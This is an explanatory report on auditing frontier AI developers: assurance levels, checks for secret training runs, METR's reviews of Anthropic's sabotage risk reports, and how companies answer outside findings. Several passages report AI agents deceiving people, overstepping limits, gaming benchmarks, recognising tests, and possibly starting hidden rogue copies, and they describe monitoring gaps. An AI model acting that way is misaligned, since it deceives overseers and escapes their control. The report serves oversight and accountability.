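This is a strong argument for having a public body set the limits for severe risks, as aviation regulators do. Murray and colleagues hope that estimates of expected harm will give regulators a better basis for limits than capability thresholds do. Barnett and Thiergart's proposal to halt development over unjustified assumptions goes further, and adopting it now might require regulators to stop much current work. If a regulator set a numerical limit today, developers could also be unable to show with the available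 evidence that they had met it, as with the sample safety case.

A regulator would also have to consider the combined risk from all developers. If ten companies each released an assistant that added $20 million a year to ransomware losses, each would stay within the limit in the example, but the total would be $200 million. Neither a single developer's safety case nor an audit of one company would reveal this.

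An auditor can inform these decisions but should not make them. For the coding assistant, the auditor might report that the best estimate of the added loss is $10 million a year, that the evidence does not rule out $73 million, and that nobody has tested the procedure for blocking new jailbreaks. The board or regulator could then ask for a larger trial, limit the assistant to known customers, or accept the risk, and would have to take formal responsibility for that choice.

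## How much confidence can an audit provide?

A board that accepts a risk on an auditor's advice needs to know how thoroughly the auditor looked. An auditor could report "we found no problems" after three weeks of tests or after three years inside the company. Accountants address this by giving each conclusion a level of assurance, and Brundage and colleagues have adapted the idea for frontier AI.

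### Limited and reasonable assurance

Accountants check many things besides financial results, such as a company's report on its carbon emissions. The international standard for this work, the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), sets out two levels of assurance. To give reasonable assurance, the accountant gathers enough evidence to make the risk of approving a seriously wrong report acceptably low, then states an opinion, such as "the emissions report is accurate in all important respects". To give limited assurance, the accountant does less work, accepts a higher risk, and says only whether they found anything to suggest a serious error.

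Neither reasonable nor limited assurance has a numerical value. FRAS Canada's *What is the difference between reasonable and limited assurance?* explains that limited assurance can range from barely more than inconsequential to just below reasonable assurance. Accountants include a summary of their work in a limited assurance report because readers can't judge the conclusion from the label alone.

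Suppose an AI developer claims that its staff approved every new permission for its agents last year. The log has 100,000 entries, and 1% of them lack an approval. An auditor who checks 20 random entries will miss the problem about 82% of the time (0.99²⁰) and can honestly report finding no missing approvals. Checking 300 entries reduces the chance of missing it to about 5%.

### Error, fraud and public expectations

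This calculation assumes that no one has tampered with the log. If managers had deleted the 1,000 unapproved entries, an auditor could check every remaining entry and find nothing wrong.

Financial auditors distinguish fraud from error by whether the false statement was intentional. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of listed companies, requires them to seek reasonable assurance against both. But the PCAOB's *AS 2401* warns that methods effective against errors may miss fraud. Managers can withhold or forge documents, and several employees can agree on a false explanation. Auditors have no special training in spotting forgeries, and even a well-run audit may miss a fraud.

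Auditors can make fraud harder by arriving unannounced, questioning a company's customers and suppliers, or visiting sites the company did not expect them to choose. An AI auditor could similarly ask a cloud provider how many chips the developer rents. The PCAOB describes fraud that begins when managers report a false figure they see as temporary and expect to correct when business improves. Someone at an AI developer could likewise leave a failed safety test out of a report, expecting to fix the fault before launch.

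The IAASB's *Fraud and Going Concern in an Audit of Financial Statements* asks how auditing standards should respond to the expectations gap, in which the public expects more of auditors than auditors promise. According to FRAS Canada, the accountancy body ACCA divides this gap into three parts. The knowledge gap is the difference between what the public thinks auditors do and what they actually do. The performance gap arises when auditors do less than their standards require, and the evolution gap arises when they meet the standards but society needs more.

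The Center for Audit Quality, which represents US audit firms, most often blames the knowledge gap (CAQ, 2021). This explanation is convenient for auditors because they could then close the gap by educating the public instead of doing more work. In *The Auditor's Responsibility for Fraud Detection*, the SEC, the US securities regulator, criticises auditors who begin by stressing the limits of their responsibility. It worries that this attitude makes them less sceptical and so less likely to find fraud.

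AI auditors face all three gaps. Clearer reports would help with the knowledge gap, but nobody can measure a performance gap until there are standards for a rigorous AI audit.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At AAL-1 and AAL-2, auditors can find mistakes but are less likely to find intentional deception. At AAL-3 and AAL-4, they also look for deception. Auditors examine more of the company at each higher level, so they are less likely to assume that a finding about one part applies to the whole.

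| | AAL-1: limited | AAL-2: moderate | AAL-3: high | AAL-4: very high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | A few weeks to a few months | Months at least | Several years | Continuous |
| Access to systems | Black-box, with several versions, chain of thought and removable filters | Gray-box, with samples of training data and logs | White-box for all models, with training data and detailed computing records | Adds tamper-evident logs across the company's computers |
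| Access to the company | Written statements, organisation chart, key staff | Safety cases, decision records, past incidents, staff in several departments | Any process, decision or relevant employee | Adds short-notice inspections by several independent teams |
| Main methods | Private capability tests, limited red-teaming | Repeating some internal tests, extensive red-teaming, checking for sandbagging | Continuous monitoring, study of model internals, review of major decisions as they happen | Tests of chips and of the monitoring itself, rewards for whistleblowers |
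| Can detect | Obvious dangers and glaring gaps between policy and documents | Negligence, selective reporting, basic security failures | Most concealment, large hidden training runs | Fairly small hidden runs, secret systems without safeguards |
| Can miss | Skills that need expert elicitation; anything hidden on purpose | Problems outside the samples; sophisticated fraud | Sabotaged monitoring, tampered chips, wide collusion | Completely new ways to cheat |
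| Untested assumptions | The company's statements are true | The samples are typical and the company is not actively deceiving the auditors | The monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | The verification methods have no unknown flaws |
| Estimated cost | $300,000–$600,000 | About $1 million or more | Several million dollars a year | Several million dollars a year |
| Readiness, as of January 2026 | Achievable now | Early to mid-2026 | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

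A typical AAL-1 conclusion would be that, in three weeks of testing through an API, the auditors found no evidence that the system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. This conclusion has the same form as one in a limited assurance report. The AAL-1 conclusion applies to one system, goes out of date quickly and reveals little about the rest of the company.

At AAL-2, auditors rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves. They might report that they repeated the developer's capability tests and confirmed that the developer followed its release procedure for one product. They also check most or all of the developer's safety case, and use statistical tests to confirm that the model they examined is the one in use.

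At AAL-3, auditors can examine anything the company does. They might report that they can see all major training runs and deployments as they happen, and that the computing records show no undisclosed run above an agreed size. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that someone who expected the company to cheat whenever it could would still not rely on such a conclusion when the stakes were very high.

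AAL-4 borrows from arms control and is meant for parties who each have to assume that the other may cheat, such as the United States and China if they agreed on AI safety rules. Auditors might confirm that a company had kept to agreed limits on fine-tuning for dangerous capabilities, even allowing for attempts to evade the checks. Governments would probably have to take part, because some of the evidence could involve national security.

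Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Their cost estimates are rough, and the lowest may be too low for an investigation that relies heavily on AI tools. In one such investigation, into the Hugging Face break-in, computing alone cost about $400,000. Automation could lower costs, but auditors may spend more on computing as the consequences of missing something grow.

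### Checking for a secret training run

Suppose a developer claims that it did no large training runs last year except the ones it announced. Its 100,000 chips gave it 100,000 chip-years of computing. It says it used 40,000 for announced training, 45,000 for serving customers and 10,000 for small experiments, and it attributes the other 5,000 to repairs and idle time. The developer and its auditors agree that a run counts as large if it uses at least 4,000 chip-years, so those 5,000 would be enough for one.

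At AAL-1, the auditors have the developer's written statement and access to one product. They might spot an obvious contradiction, such as a document that mentions an unfamiliar model. Otherwise they can report only that the developer denies making such a run and that they did not verify the denial.

For AAL-2, the developer also hands over its computing records. The auditors add up the figures, notice the missing 5,000 chip-years and ask the engineers about them. They may find a run that a team forgot to list. If a sample of repair logs explains most of the gap, the auditors can report that the records they examined were consistent with the claim. They should not endorse the claim itself, because the developer could have disguised a secret run as customer traffic. Brundage and colleagues include undisclosed training runs among the things an AAL-2 audit cannot detect.

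AAL-3 auditors can monitor every chip on the developer's list and check whether the supposed customer traffic looks like training. If this cuts the unexplained computing to 500 chip-years, they can say with high confidence that no undisclosed run reached 4,000 chip-years, provided the list is complete and the monitoring software is accurate.

The auditors still could not rule out a smaller but important training run. The unexplained 500 chip-years are 1.25% of the computing that went into the announced models, and Sharkey and colleagues describe a fine-tuning method that drastically improved a model using 1% or less of the computing that went into training it. The auditors therefore need to state the size of run they ruled out, since a reader could take "no large training run" to mean "no important training run".

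AAL-4 auditors would test the assumptions behind the monitoring. They could inspect data centres at short notice, reward employees who reveal unlisted chips, and take apart a random sample of chips to look for tampering. If the developer had altered 5,000 of its 100,000 chips to hide a year-long run, a sample of 60 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one altered chip. If it had altered only 1,000, the auditors would need a sample of about 300 for the same chance. At $30,000 a chip, destroying 60 would cost $1.8 million and destroying 300 would cost $9 million. Checking for small secret runs this way could use up the whole budget that Brundage and colleagues suggest.

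If the inspections found nothing, the auditors could report that no large undisclosed training run had taken place, since the inspections are meant to detect one even if the developer tries to hide it. That conclusion could still be wrong if someone had tampered with the chips in a way the auditors' tests do not detect.

Other claims would be harder to check with computing records. An employee could copy a model's weights onto a USB stick using very little computing. Brundage and colleagues therefore think it is very difficult to be confident that a company has left out nothing important, and they suggest combining computing records with rewards for whistleblowers.

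### What auditors have achieved since January 2026

AAL-1 is clearly achievable. In June, METR (2026) assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol through an API, with access to the model's raw chain of thought, a version without safeguards, and the company's answers to a questionnaire. This resembles AAL-1 access, although OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve what METR published.

OpenAI's agreements with four outside assessors in November come closer to AAL-2. Under the terms Mowshowitz describes, Apollo Research will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months. They will see unreleased models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring systems, and can speak to researchers. One claim they will check is that OpenAI's models have not tried to subvert the company's safeguards during internal use. Separately, METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement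 learning run, and will set its own priorities within the agreed access.

The length and depth of Apollo's work fit AAL-2, but its scope is narrower. It concentrates on whether models could work against their developer, while an AAL-2 audit would cover company practices more broadly. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions, but readers still would not learn what the employee said.

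These agreements came months after the date by which Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-2 could be ready. Even if Apollo started on the day OpenAI signed, it would not finish until mid-March 2027.

Embedded assessments may also be a step towards AAL-3. Charnock and colleagues, who favour continuous assessment, also want detailed public reports at least every three months. Brundage and colleagues suggested placing auditors inside companies as a simple way to monitor them without new technology. But embedded assessors could reach AAL-3 only if they had the right to examine any part of the company, and OpenAI has agreed to much less.

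The promises that six companies made to the White House in December do not guarantee even AAL-2. Stan reports that the companies have until 31 January, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors, to put in place minimum internal standards for their technical safety controls. An auditor who starts promptly may therefore have to wait for the standards before checking whether a company meets them.

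AVERI, the nonprofit behind much of this proposal, wants to run pilot audits and write more detailed rules. Brundage's *The Launch of AVERI* calls the existing AEF-1 standard an early "bronze standard" that the field should follow with a "gold standard". AEF-1 covers basic facts about an assessment, such as who carried it out, its scope, and any limits on access or publication. The gold standard would settle practical questions, such as when a company must share information about training and whether auditors should use company laptops.

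### Is AAL-1 really an audit?

Brundage and colleagues concede that AAL-1 work would not qualify as an audit under some professional standards. They include it because it provides useful evidence beyond a company's self-assessment and gives auditors a starting point. These are better reasons for doing the work than for calling it an audit. Accountants use separate terms for audits and less thorough reviews, and calling this work an "AAL-1 review" would be less likely to mislead customers.

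The word "audit" is already used loosely. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026) surveys both proposed and completed audits of how the parts of AI systems work together. Over 66% were concepts or proposals, most lacked an independent external auditor, and more than half did not specify who the auditor would be. The survey concludes that these audits resemble evaluations more than formal audits.

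When accountants can't get enough evidence and a qualified conclusion would not be adequate, the IAASB requires them either to decline to give a conclusion or to withdraw where the law allows. AI auditors should be able to do the same. A company that blocks an AAL-2 audit halfway through should not automatically receive an AAL-1 report, because the auditors may no longer trust the statements on which AAL-1 depends.

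### When readers mistake confidence for safety

An assurance level measures how confident the auditors are in their conclusions, not how safe the company is. Auditors could conclude at AAL-3 that a developer's safeguards are terrible, even if a more cautious developer has only an AAL-1 report. But "AAL-3" sounds like a better grade than "AAL-1", and a sales team might well present it as a better safety rating.

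The public may also see few thorough reports with unfavorable conclusions. Brundage and colleagues expect auditors to work closely with companies, which can fix problems before the results are published. This is good for safety, but readers could come to associate high assurance levels with favorable conclusions.

Brundage and colleagues want a standard public summary that gives the audit's scope, assurance level and conclusions. This would help if companies could not advertise the assurance level on its own. Desai adds that customers need to know which safeguards the assessors examined, what they left out and whether they had the right expertise. For the developer in the training-run example, a useful summary would read, "We have high confidence that no undisclosed run exceeded 4,000 chip-years, but we have not ruled out smaller runs."

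Two auditors might also assign different levels to the same work. Brundage and colleagues describe the levels as preliminary sketches and want an oversight body to define them more precisely. They also suggest measuring whether different auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence.

One alternative is to keep accountants' two levels of assurance, which already apply to many subjects besides finance. Accountants who use them must also follow rules on ethics and quality control. But the levels do not specify whether an AI auditor needs access to model weights and training logs or must make unannounced visits, so they would work best alongside technical requirements like those in the AAL proposal.

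SOC 2 paired with AIUC-1, the certification for AI agents, is closer to a working alternative. Businesses can already use the pair to compare products, but it has no series of levels leading up to ruling out deception by the developer.

### Levels that nobody could reach

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged AAL-3 to be at least very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible. Their dates for these levels, early and late 2027, depended on significant investment starting soon. Critics could reasonably object that because the top half of the scale did not yet exist, AAL-2 may look like a middling result when it is close to the best available.

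Brundage and colleagues argue that the leading developers should start piloting AAL-3 now, so that the methods are ready when governments need them. Some of these methods require little technology, such as vetting auditors thoroughly, dividing secrets among them and paying whistleblowers. Others need research. For example, a company could use a zero-knowledge proof to prove a statement about its training data without revealing the data. Auditors could use a data diode, which sends data in only one direction, to check that a data centre was still running an approved model, and nobody could send commands back through the connection.

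The higher levels are useful even though no one can reach them yet, because they show what a lower-level audit leaves unchecked. But a law requiring AAL-4 today would encourage auditors to claim more certainty than they have. Brundage and colleagues warn that demanding the impossible leads to corner-cutting.

An AI system may also deceive auditors without the company's knowledge. In January, Brundage and colleagues thought it would be at least a few months before AI systems could carry out very sophisticated plans to undermine an audit. Company records and staff interviews would not necessarily reveal such a plan, because staff could answer honestly and still be unaware of it. Auditors would need to test the model and the monitoring software separately, and should not let the model write or edit the logs they rely on.

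## What have outside assessments found, and did companies act on them?

Outside assessors have found faults in frontier models, in their safeguards and in companies' arguments that the risk is low. Companies have corrected some of these faults, but for most serious published findings there is no public sign that they did. Nearly all of the evidence comes from tests of models and reviews of company documents. METR's work across several companies comes closest to an audit, but the companies still had a say in what the public could read.

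### What outsiders could see at the end of 2025

In their survey of outside assessment as of December 2025, Brundage and colleagues found that even the few evaluators with more than a customer's access almost never saw training data, a model's internal workings or basic documents about its training. The deepest access they knew of consisted of API testing, chains of thought, helpful-only models, a few unpublished documents, private assurances from the company and one staff interview.

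Technical problems spoiled some tests. Companies sometimes updated a model during an evaluation, or switched to a weaker version without notice when their servers were overloaded, so evaluators could not be sure which model they had tested. Some bugs appeared only after hours of testing. Companies also set very low limits on requests, a serious obstacle for anyone who needs to send thousands.

Evaluators with non-public access mostly tested whether models could help with biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber attacks and, increasingly, whether models deceived people. Specialist groups such as FAR.AI, Gray Swan and Haize Labs attacked safeguards. Brundage and colleagues knew of no explicit outside assessment of a frontier company's safety culture. Outsiders also verified little, partly because companies made few claims precise enough to verify. In September 2026, Cotra complained in *Evidence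 about risk should be transparent* that companies still did not make structured claims about risk that anyone could cleanly prove or disprove. Companies publish scores on alignment benchmarks, but Cotra points out that training may have taught the models to game them.

Coverage was uneven too. OpenAI and Anthropic worked with outside assessors regularly, while Meta, Mistral and xAI did so less consistently. Google DeepMind often mentioned outside assessors without naming them, so nobody could ask them what they had found. Brundage and colleagues knew of no outside test of a Chinese model before its release. They estimated that the whole field employed only a few hundred people full-time on frontier AI, including more than 100 technical staff at AISI.

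Brundage and colleagues based some of this survey on personal experience because they often had no published source to cite, and several of them work for groups that want more access. Still, a count of published evaluations is consistent with their findings. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traces 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, and finds that 68% were internal. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, which grades companies rather than auditing them, found that the safety frameworks of five leading developers still sometimes lacked genuinely independent audits.

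### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic wrote a pilot report on whether its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models might commit sabotage, defined as acting on their own in ways that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic considered nine ways this could happen, such as a model hiding backdoors in code for future models to use, or poisoning the data that would train those models. It concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible, and asked METR to check the argument. Brundage and colleagues place METR's review at AAL-1.

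For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR read the unredacted report, a draft review by one of Anthropic's teams and samples of data from Anthropic's alignment tests. METR also sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, including that nobody had trained the model in a way that would silently reduce a dangerous capability.

Anthropic first indicated that training had put negligible pressure on the models' written reasoning. Such pressure can teach a model to leave bad intentions out of what it writes. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Anthropic may have given its first answer in good faith, but an outsider who accepted it would have been relying on a doubtful claim.

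METR also wanted to check for misrepresentation by interviewing employees who had not seen the company's answers, but it was able to interview only one before publication. That volunteer's account matched the checklist in substance, but this is weak evidence because one person is a very small sample of a large company.

METR rated 16 of Anthropic's claims, agreeing with 14 and mostly agreeing with the other two. Its main objection was that Opus 4 might reason towards a harmful goal without writing that reasoning down, so Anthropic's tests would not reveal it. METR considered this unlikely in a model with such limited abilities. An earlier draft of the review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, while the published version lists 3 and 9, partly because Anthropic had revised its report in the meantime. Anthropic (2025) largely agreed with METR's review and the internal one, and chose to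 publish without waiting to settle the remaining disagreements.

METR's next review, *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), covered Opus 4.6, which was already in public use. METR again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it fully agreed with only 10 of the 15 claims it rated. It was uncertain about Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from the company's tests, partly because Anthropic had not studied evaluation awareness in enough depth and partly because METR already knew of misbehaviour that the tests had missed.

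Some of the evidence also looked weaker once METR examined it. Anthropic reported that none of 16 employees surveyed believed Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools. But five of the 16 had originally said this was likely or already possible, and changed their answers after the company followed up. METR could not tell how much pressure they had felt. Anthropic had also tested whether Opus 4.6 could complete a suspicious task without attracting attention. It told METR privately that these experiments had methodological problems and that the model was probably worse at this than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability but slightly more worried that other experiments had undetected faults.

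In May, METR (2026) was harsher about Anthropic's separate argument that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as negative. METR said it would probably have rejected the conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated a key field.

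| METR's review | Anthropic's conclusion about the risk | Did METR agree? | METR's view of Anthropic's evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025, sabotage by Opus 4 and 4.1 | Very low but not negligible | Yes | Strong enough overall, with three significant issues |
| March 2026, sabotage by Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible | Yes | Several supporting claims weak |
| May 2026, automated research by Opus 4.6 | Very low | Yes | Inadequate |

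METR's three overall verdicts were all endorsements, but a reader who saw only those might miss that METR was relying less and less on the company's evidence. In March, METR acknowledged that it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That record is reasonable evidence for a reviewer, but it was not available when the decision to release the model was made.

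Anthropic responded to the March review by revising its report before publication, and METR dropped two significant issues and six minor ones as a result. These revisions improved the report but don't show that the model itself changed. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of the review but did not use it, and METR rephrased only one minor point to protect confidential details. METR wants future agreements to limit the company to redactions.

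### The review of gpt-oss

In 2025, OpenAI asked outsiders to review its fine-tuning tests of gpt-oss. OpenAI ran the tests to find out whether a malicious user could fine-tune the model until it crossed the "High" threshold for biology or cyberattacks in the company's safety framework. Over several weeks, the reviewers read records of the tests and details of the fine-tuning method, then recommended improvements.

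OpenAI published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others, which is more than most developers do. The review came before the release, when OpenAI could still have changed the model. But the documented changes were to how OpenAI estimated the danger, and OpenAI does not report that the review led it to change the model it released.

OpenAI's contracts limit what outside assessors can disclose. The company reviews and approves their publications for confidentiality and accuracy. Under sample terms it has published, its confidential information includes the outputs of unreleased models and any work an assessor produces using them. An assessor who found something alarming in a checkpoint that OpenAI never released would therefore need permission to disclose it.

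### METR's Frontier Risk Report

In May 2026, METR published a broader assessment of the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally between 16 February and 16 March. METR assessed whether these agents could start a "rogue deployment", in which AI agents operate on their own without human approval or knowledge. For example, an agent with access to a company's computers might start extra copies of itself and keep them running where no employee would look.

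The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and the models' raw chains of thought, along with unpublished information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how quickly AI was improving. METR combined this with its own tests and with system cards and other public research. Because it was assessing companies rather than a single new product, it could include models that the public might never use.

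METR sorted the evidence into means, motive and opportunity. Means are the harmful actions an agent can carry out. To assess them, METR used six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, ranging from hacking METR's own infrastructure to working out how to mimic sunlight. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) explains that agents could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to check. On MirrorCode, a benchmark in which agents recreate a complex program without seeing its source code, they completed tasks that would take people weeks. They were much weaker at tasks that required strategic judgment, stealth or anticipating an opponent, all of which would help an agent keep a rogue deployment hidden.

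To assess motive, METR collected incidents from public reports, companies' private disclosures and its own tests. It rated each one for how far the agent had knowingly exceeded its instructions and how hard it had tried to hide this. Agents facing difficult tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish, or to appear to have finished. The Hugging Face break-in is an example of such overreach. But outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no case in which an agent had done something egregious to gain long-term power. METR gave little weight to propensity benchmarks or staged demonstrations, which is sensible because models can easily recognise some of them as tests.

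Opportunity depends on whether the company would stop the agent. METR found weaknesses in the monitoring of internal agents, both in this work and at OpenAI in October 2026, but companies' monitors had caught many cases of real misbehaviour. The most capable models also had to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems, so METR thought monitoring this reasoning would probably work. It based this judgment partly on private information about the models' design and on the companies' statements that they had not intentionally trained the reasoning to look legible.

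METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment. They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one going if the company had made shutting it down a high priority. METR says the depth of access let it put this limit on the risk without the caveats its earlier projects needed.

The second half of that conclusion is reassuring only if somebody investigates, and a company that never suspects a rogue deployment has no reason to begin a high-priority search for it. METR also expected agents to become substantially better at sustaining such deployments within months, so a finding from March may not apply to the models in use in December. METR tentatively planned a second round for late 2026, and its website now lists Amazon among the companies taking part in its pilot assessments.

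The companies had less control over this report than over METR's earlier reviews. METR first wrote each company a private report, and the company decided which of its confidential information METR could publish. The companies had no right to approve the public report, but METR sent them a draft a week before publication and made minor edits for accuracy or to add information.

The companies still had considerable influence over the report. Any company could leave without public notice before approving the use of its information, so readers cannot tell whether a fifth company started and then withdrew. Companies could also redact or anonymise details about themselves, and METR mentioned this only when it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and it tried not to invite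 comparisons between companies. It attributes some of these choices to its need for good working relationships. The report is useful for judging the industry's overall position in early 2026, but customers and regulators cannot tell from it which of the four companies had the worst controls.

### How often do companies respond in public?

METR's reviews are a few well-documented cases. To look for a general pattern, a Harvard team led by Stephen Casper collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. The resulting Belfer Center paper, *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026), identifies 1,120 distinct findings in those reports.

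Many findings call for no response, such as that a model is good at mathematics. The team therefore kept only adverse findings from actual tests that concerned an identifiable model or developer and that might pose a credible hazard according to the developers' own public safety frameworks. Of the 211 that remained, 179 met criteria for significant risk that the team had set in advance.

For each of the 179, they looked for a public response that was specific and proportionate. The company had to describe a particular measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and explicitly attribute it to the finding. For example, if AISI reported that a certain jailbreak defeated a chatbot's filters, a statement that the company takes safety seriously would not count. A new filter would count only if the company said it had added the filter because of AISI's report.

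| Findings | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All distinct findings | 1,120 | |
| Adverse findings that may pose a credible hazard | 211 | 19% of all findings |
| Findings that met the significant-risk criteria | 179 | 85% of the 211 |
| Significant-risk findings with a specific and proportionate public response | 25 | 14% of the 179 |
| Significant-risk findings without one | 154 | 86% of the 179 |
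| Adverse findings with documented policy uptake | 40 | 19% of the 211 |
| Adverse findings that led to binding policy action | 1 | Less than 1% of the 211 |

Companies may have acted on some of the 86% of serious findings without saying so publicly, so the figure does not measure how many they ignored. A company may fix a weakness quietly because an announcement would tell attackers where to look. If its own staff found the problem first, it has no reason to credit an outsider. It may also have answered the evaluators well in private, as Anthropic did with several of METR's questions. Companies had only a few months to respond to findings from the summer of 2026 before the study came out, and retraining a model can take longer than that.

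The definition also appears to exclude some useful responses, because it covers only changes to a model, a safeguard or access. For example, OpenAI's changes to its gpt-oss experiments improved a test, and Anthropic's corrections after METR's questions improved a risk report. Coders also had to decide whether each response was proportionate to the risk, and reasonable people could disagree about that.

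Other gaps in the record could make companies look better than they are. The team could count only published findings, so it would have missed any adverse results kept private under a contract and any failure to act on them. Even when a company responded publicly, its new safeguard may not have fixed the problem. Casper has long argued for stronger outside scrutiny, which is a reason to examine the coding closely, but anyone can challenge a classification by citing a company's public statement.

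The overall result would be reassuring only if unannounced fixes were very common. If companies had silently fixed half of the 154 findings, 77 would remain, or 43% of the significant-risk total. Nobody outside the companies knows whether the true share is higher or lower than half, and customers cannot rely on a fix they have never heard about. The Belfer Center team therefore concludes only that the public evidence does not show that developers consistently respond in a way outsiders can verify.

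The policy figures are also low, but a single test result would rarely justify a new law. The team compared AI evaluators with the bodies that oversee food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and recommended formal arrangements for responding to findings, fixing problems and checking the fixes. Whether the law should require companies to respond is a separate question from whether they respond now.

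### Changes that followed outside work

The clearest example of a quick fix is from 2025, when the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that tests AI models, found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can operate a computer for its user. An attacker who combined the flaws with a method of hijacking the agent could have taken control of the user's session and impersonated the user on websites where they were logged in. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day. In September 2025, Anthropic also said it had strengthened its defences against jailbreaks after US and UK government testers found ways around them.

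A model's tendency to cheat or deceive is much harder to repair than a security flaw, which engineers can sometimes patch in a day because they know which piece of software is at fault. The developer may not know which part of the training caused the tendency, and the new version of the model may have learned to behave well only when it suspects a test.

One change to training followed an outside recommendation. METR had advised Anthropic to avoid unnecessary training pressure on its models' written reasoning. METR reports that Anthropic suggested steps in this direction for future models and later explained in the system card for Claude Haiku 4.5 how it had dealt with such pressure. It is hard to say how much the recommendation mattered, because Anthropic's own researchers might have made the change anyway.

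According to Cotra, OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing reinforcement learning to improve safety after a wave of incidents in 2026. Slower training is a far bigger sacrifice for a developer than a new filter. METR had warned in May that agents routinely overstepped their limits, but the companies linked the slowdown to the incidents. The slowdown is therefore weak evidence that an assessment alone can persuade a company to make such a sacrifice.

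OpenAI's handling of the gpt-oss review would be a good model for how companies record their responses to outside assessments. For every serious finding, a company could publish whether it accepted the finding, what it changed and why it rejected any recommendation. If the details would help attackers, it could delay publication or have the original evaluators confirm that the fix worked. A future version of the Belfer Center study could then distinguish problems that companies fixed without announcing it from those they left alone.

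## Who chooses, pays and checks the auditors?

A company that hired an auditor unlikely to find much could look safer than it is, even if it responded publicly to every finding. Frontier companies largely control what outsiders assess, who tests, who pays and what becomes public, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026). Some companies invite evaluators in and others commission and pay them, but in both cases the company sets the terms.

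### How a company can influence its auditor

A company can influence an audit by choosing the auditor. Suppose a developer asks two firms to examine its safeguards. One wants two months and the right to publish, while the other offers to finish in two weeks and keep the report private. The developer can limit the audit by picking the second firm, even if everyone involved is honest. Developers may also hire outsiders for reasons that have little to do with independence. The Frontier Model Forum's *Implementing Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* lists supplementing a company's own expertise as one purpose of outside assessment. A developer that wants only expertise has no particular reason to look for an auditor who will disagree with it.

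The way auditors are paid can also bias them. A fee that depends on a favourable result is unacceptable, but even an auditor on a fixed fee may hope for more work from the same client next year. Brundage and colleagues warn that the resulting bias can be unconscious.

Even an unpaid evaluator needs access to the model. If a critical report leads the developer to offer less access next time, the evaluator may have nothing left to study. Access also affects which questions evaluators ask. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* points out that the access an evaluator receives shapes its whole method.

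Finally, the company may control what the public learns. When Anthropic's chief executive proposed embedding evaluators in September, he kept a right to redact material that was proprietary, legally privileged or sensitive for security, but ruled out redacting a finding just because it was unfavourable. Lilian Edwards, a law professor whom Krywko interviewed, expects redactions to be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one".

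Solving some of these problems can leave the others in place. If a regulator chose the auditor and a public fund paid, the developer could still allow only a week of testing and redact the worst finding as proprietary. If the law guaranteed full access and publication but let the developer choose and pay the auditor, the auditor could still avoid looking very hard for problems, even if it published everything it found.

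Embedding auditors in a company improves their access but also risks making them less independent. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that embedded auditors go to staff drinks on Fridays and start to see the employees as friends. Edwards calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". A company could rotate the auditors to reduce this risk, but each new team would have to learn how the company works.

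### Enron and the limits of reform

Enron, a US energy company, collapsed in an accounting scandal in 2001. It had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. Andersen could therefore end up auditing work it had helped design, and its internal incentives favoured keeping Enron satisfied.

The US Congress passed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, which reduced conflicts of interest between consulting and auditing and created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect auditors. But auditors continued to depend on their clients for income. According to Brundage and colleagues, PCAOB inspections have repeatedly raised concerns about box-ticking and lax attention to detail. An inspector of AI auditors could likewise expose bad audits without removing the auditors' incentive to please their clients.

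Consulting could create similar problems in AI. After the promises of embedded evaluation in September, Anthropic partnered with the consulting firm Accenture to set up an evaluation practice. If that practice ever assessed Anthropic, it would be judging a business partner.

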